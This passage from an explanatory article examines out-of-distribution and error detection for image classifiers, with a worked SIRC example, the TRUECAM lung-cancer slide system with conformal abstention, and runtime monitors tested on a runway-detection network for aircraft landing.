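When the residual is average, the bracket equals 1.05 and the score depends almost entirely on softmax confidence. A larva with a confidence of 0.909 scores 0.10, and an ambiguous one with a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.52. A stone with a confidence of 0.909 but a residual five standard deviations above the mean has a bracket of 8.4 and scores 0.76. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both the stone and the ambiguous larva.

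Because of the multiplication, SIRC can still miss an unfamiliar input on which the classifier is extremely confident, unless the residual is very large. If the classifier gave the same stone a confidence of 0.9999, for example, the stone's score would be only 0.0008, lower than the ordinary larva's.

### Should a system flag every shift?

The main disagreement is over whether to flag the 150 photographs from the new camera, because the classifier gets four out of five of them right. Everyone would want to flag the 50 unknown species, since the classifier can only be wrong about them.

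The case for flagging them all is that nobody has checked the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions. We know the 20% error rate only because the example is invented. In a real survey, the biologists would have measured the 5% error rate on the usual camera and would have no labels from the new one. An error detector has the same problem, because they would have tested its confidence scores on the usual camera too. A shift that makes the classifier unreliable can also make its confidence scores unreliable.

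The case for flagging only likely errors is that withholding 120 correct answers is a drawback, and that a model should cope with covariate shift, as Tamang and colleagues argue. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is OOD. Guérin and colleagues add that researchers can easily measure error detection by running the model on the labelled collections they have. But these measurements cover only the kinds of shift for which someone has collected labelled images.

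Labels from the new conditions would settle much of the disagreement. If a taxonomist checked all 150 photographs and found 30 errors, the biologists could be 95% confident that the error rate with this camera lies between about 14% and 27%. They could then decide whether to accept that rate or retrain the classifier. Without these labels, flagging everything from the new camera is the safer choice if a wrong answer could do serious harm and an expert has time to look. It is harder to justify if the biologists would have no answer without the model's.

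### Lung-cancer slides

TRUECAM, a system for reading microscope slides of lung cancer, has separate components for unfamiliar slides and uncertain diagnoses. Vanderbilt Health researchers developed it with colleagues in Hong Kong, and Vanderbilt Health announced its publication in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 23 June 2026. The system is designed to distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which call for different treatments. Because slide images are so large, the model classifies small tiles and averages the results for each patient.

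The journal paper, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describes three components:

1. SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier, estimates how far a slide is from the training data and rejects slides that don't belong to the task.
2. A filter removes ambiguous tiles, which give little information about the type of cancer.
3. Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of plausible ones. If the set contains both types, the system abstains and a pathologist decides.

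In its simplest form, conformal prediction uses patients with known diagnoses to find a cut-off. If the model gives the correct type a probability of at least 0.3 for 95% of these patients, the cut-off is 0.3. For a new patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, only the first type passes, so the system reports it. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both pass and the system abstains. The types that pass will include the true one for about 95% of future patients, provided that they come from the same population.

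The 5% limit is on errors as a share of all patients, including those who get no definite answer. If the system abstained on 15 of 100 patients and made five errors, the error rate among its 85 answers would be 5.9%.

In a preprint, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested TRUECAM on 941 slides from one American collection and 1,306 from another. On the first collection, with a standard image network and a 5% limit, TRUECAM reduced the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than four and abstained on about 15. The error rate fell by 72% with the 5% limit and by 93.8% with a 1% limit. Versions built on large models already trained on many kinds of slide made fewer errors to begin with and abstained less often.

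Abstaining doesn't account for all of this improvement. SNGP alone, with the other two components switched off, raised patient-level accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed the lung slides with an equal number of slides of other cancers, such as bladder and eye cancers. The original models often labelled these as one of the two lung cancers. TRUECAM detected them before making a diagnosis, and its error rate stayed the same as on lung slides alone. This step also protects the conformal guarantee, which doesn't cover patients from a different population.

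The foreign slides came from the same source as the first lung collection, so the detector was less likely to succeed just by recognising images from a different laboratory. But they all showed cancers of other organs, and a third type of lung cancer would probably be harder to detect because it would look more like the training slides. The researchers used archived slides, so the results don't show how pathologists in a hospital would work with the system or how many slides it would pass to them.

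### Landing an aircraft

Aviation engineers usually begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a camera that finds the runway, these might include daylight, clear weather and a limited range of approach angles. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 concept paper in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines this domain for machine-learning components. According to Dario and colleagues, the agency also stresses the need for OOD monitoring and recommends that training data represent the specified domain.

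According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance names three things to monitor while a system is running: its input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper argues that engineers already have methods for monitoring the first two but not the third. It proposes checking whether the internal features that the network's position estimate depends on are present, and discarding the estimate if they are not.

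A check on operating conditions is easier to justify with numbers than a learned detector. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a driving component approved only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses occur outside Germany, and a location check recognises 99% of those, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Engineers can't calculate such a figure for a learned detector without a representative sample of out-of-scope uses.

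Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds runways. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approved approach. The second, an OOD monitor, rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third, a model-scope monitor, draws boxes around the internal features of correct detections and rejects predictions whose features fall outside those boxes. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network hadn't seen. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

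| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of all images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. Dario and colleagues present this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but the reduction came mainly from rejecting two fifths of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the share to about 12%. The images that the OOD monitor rejected were hardly more likely to contain errors than the rest, while errors were more common among those that the model-scope monitor rejected.

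The order was reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images artificially. The table shows the most severe fog and the most severe noise.

| Images | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: images rejected | OOD monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: images rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% | 17.0% | 27% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 13.2% | 6% |

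The fog results partly support both positions. The network was right about 71% of the foggy images, and the OOD monitor withheld nearly all of those correct answers. The model-scope monitor withheld far fewer of them but missed almost three quarters of the errors. Heavy noise gives a much stronger case for flagging every shift, because the network was usually wrong and the model-scope monitor, which is designed to catch its errors, missed 94% of them.

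Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images, which are rare in practice. But they conclude that on ordinary flights the monitors still reject too many correct predictions to be used in safety-critical systems.
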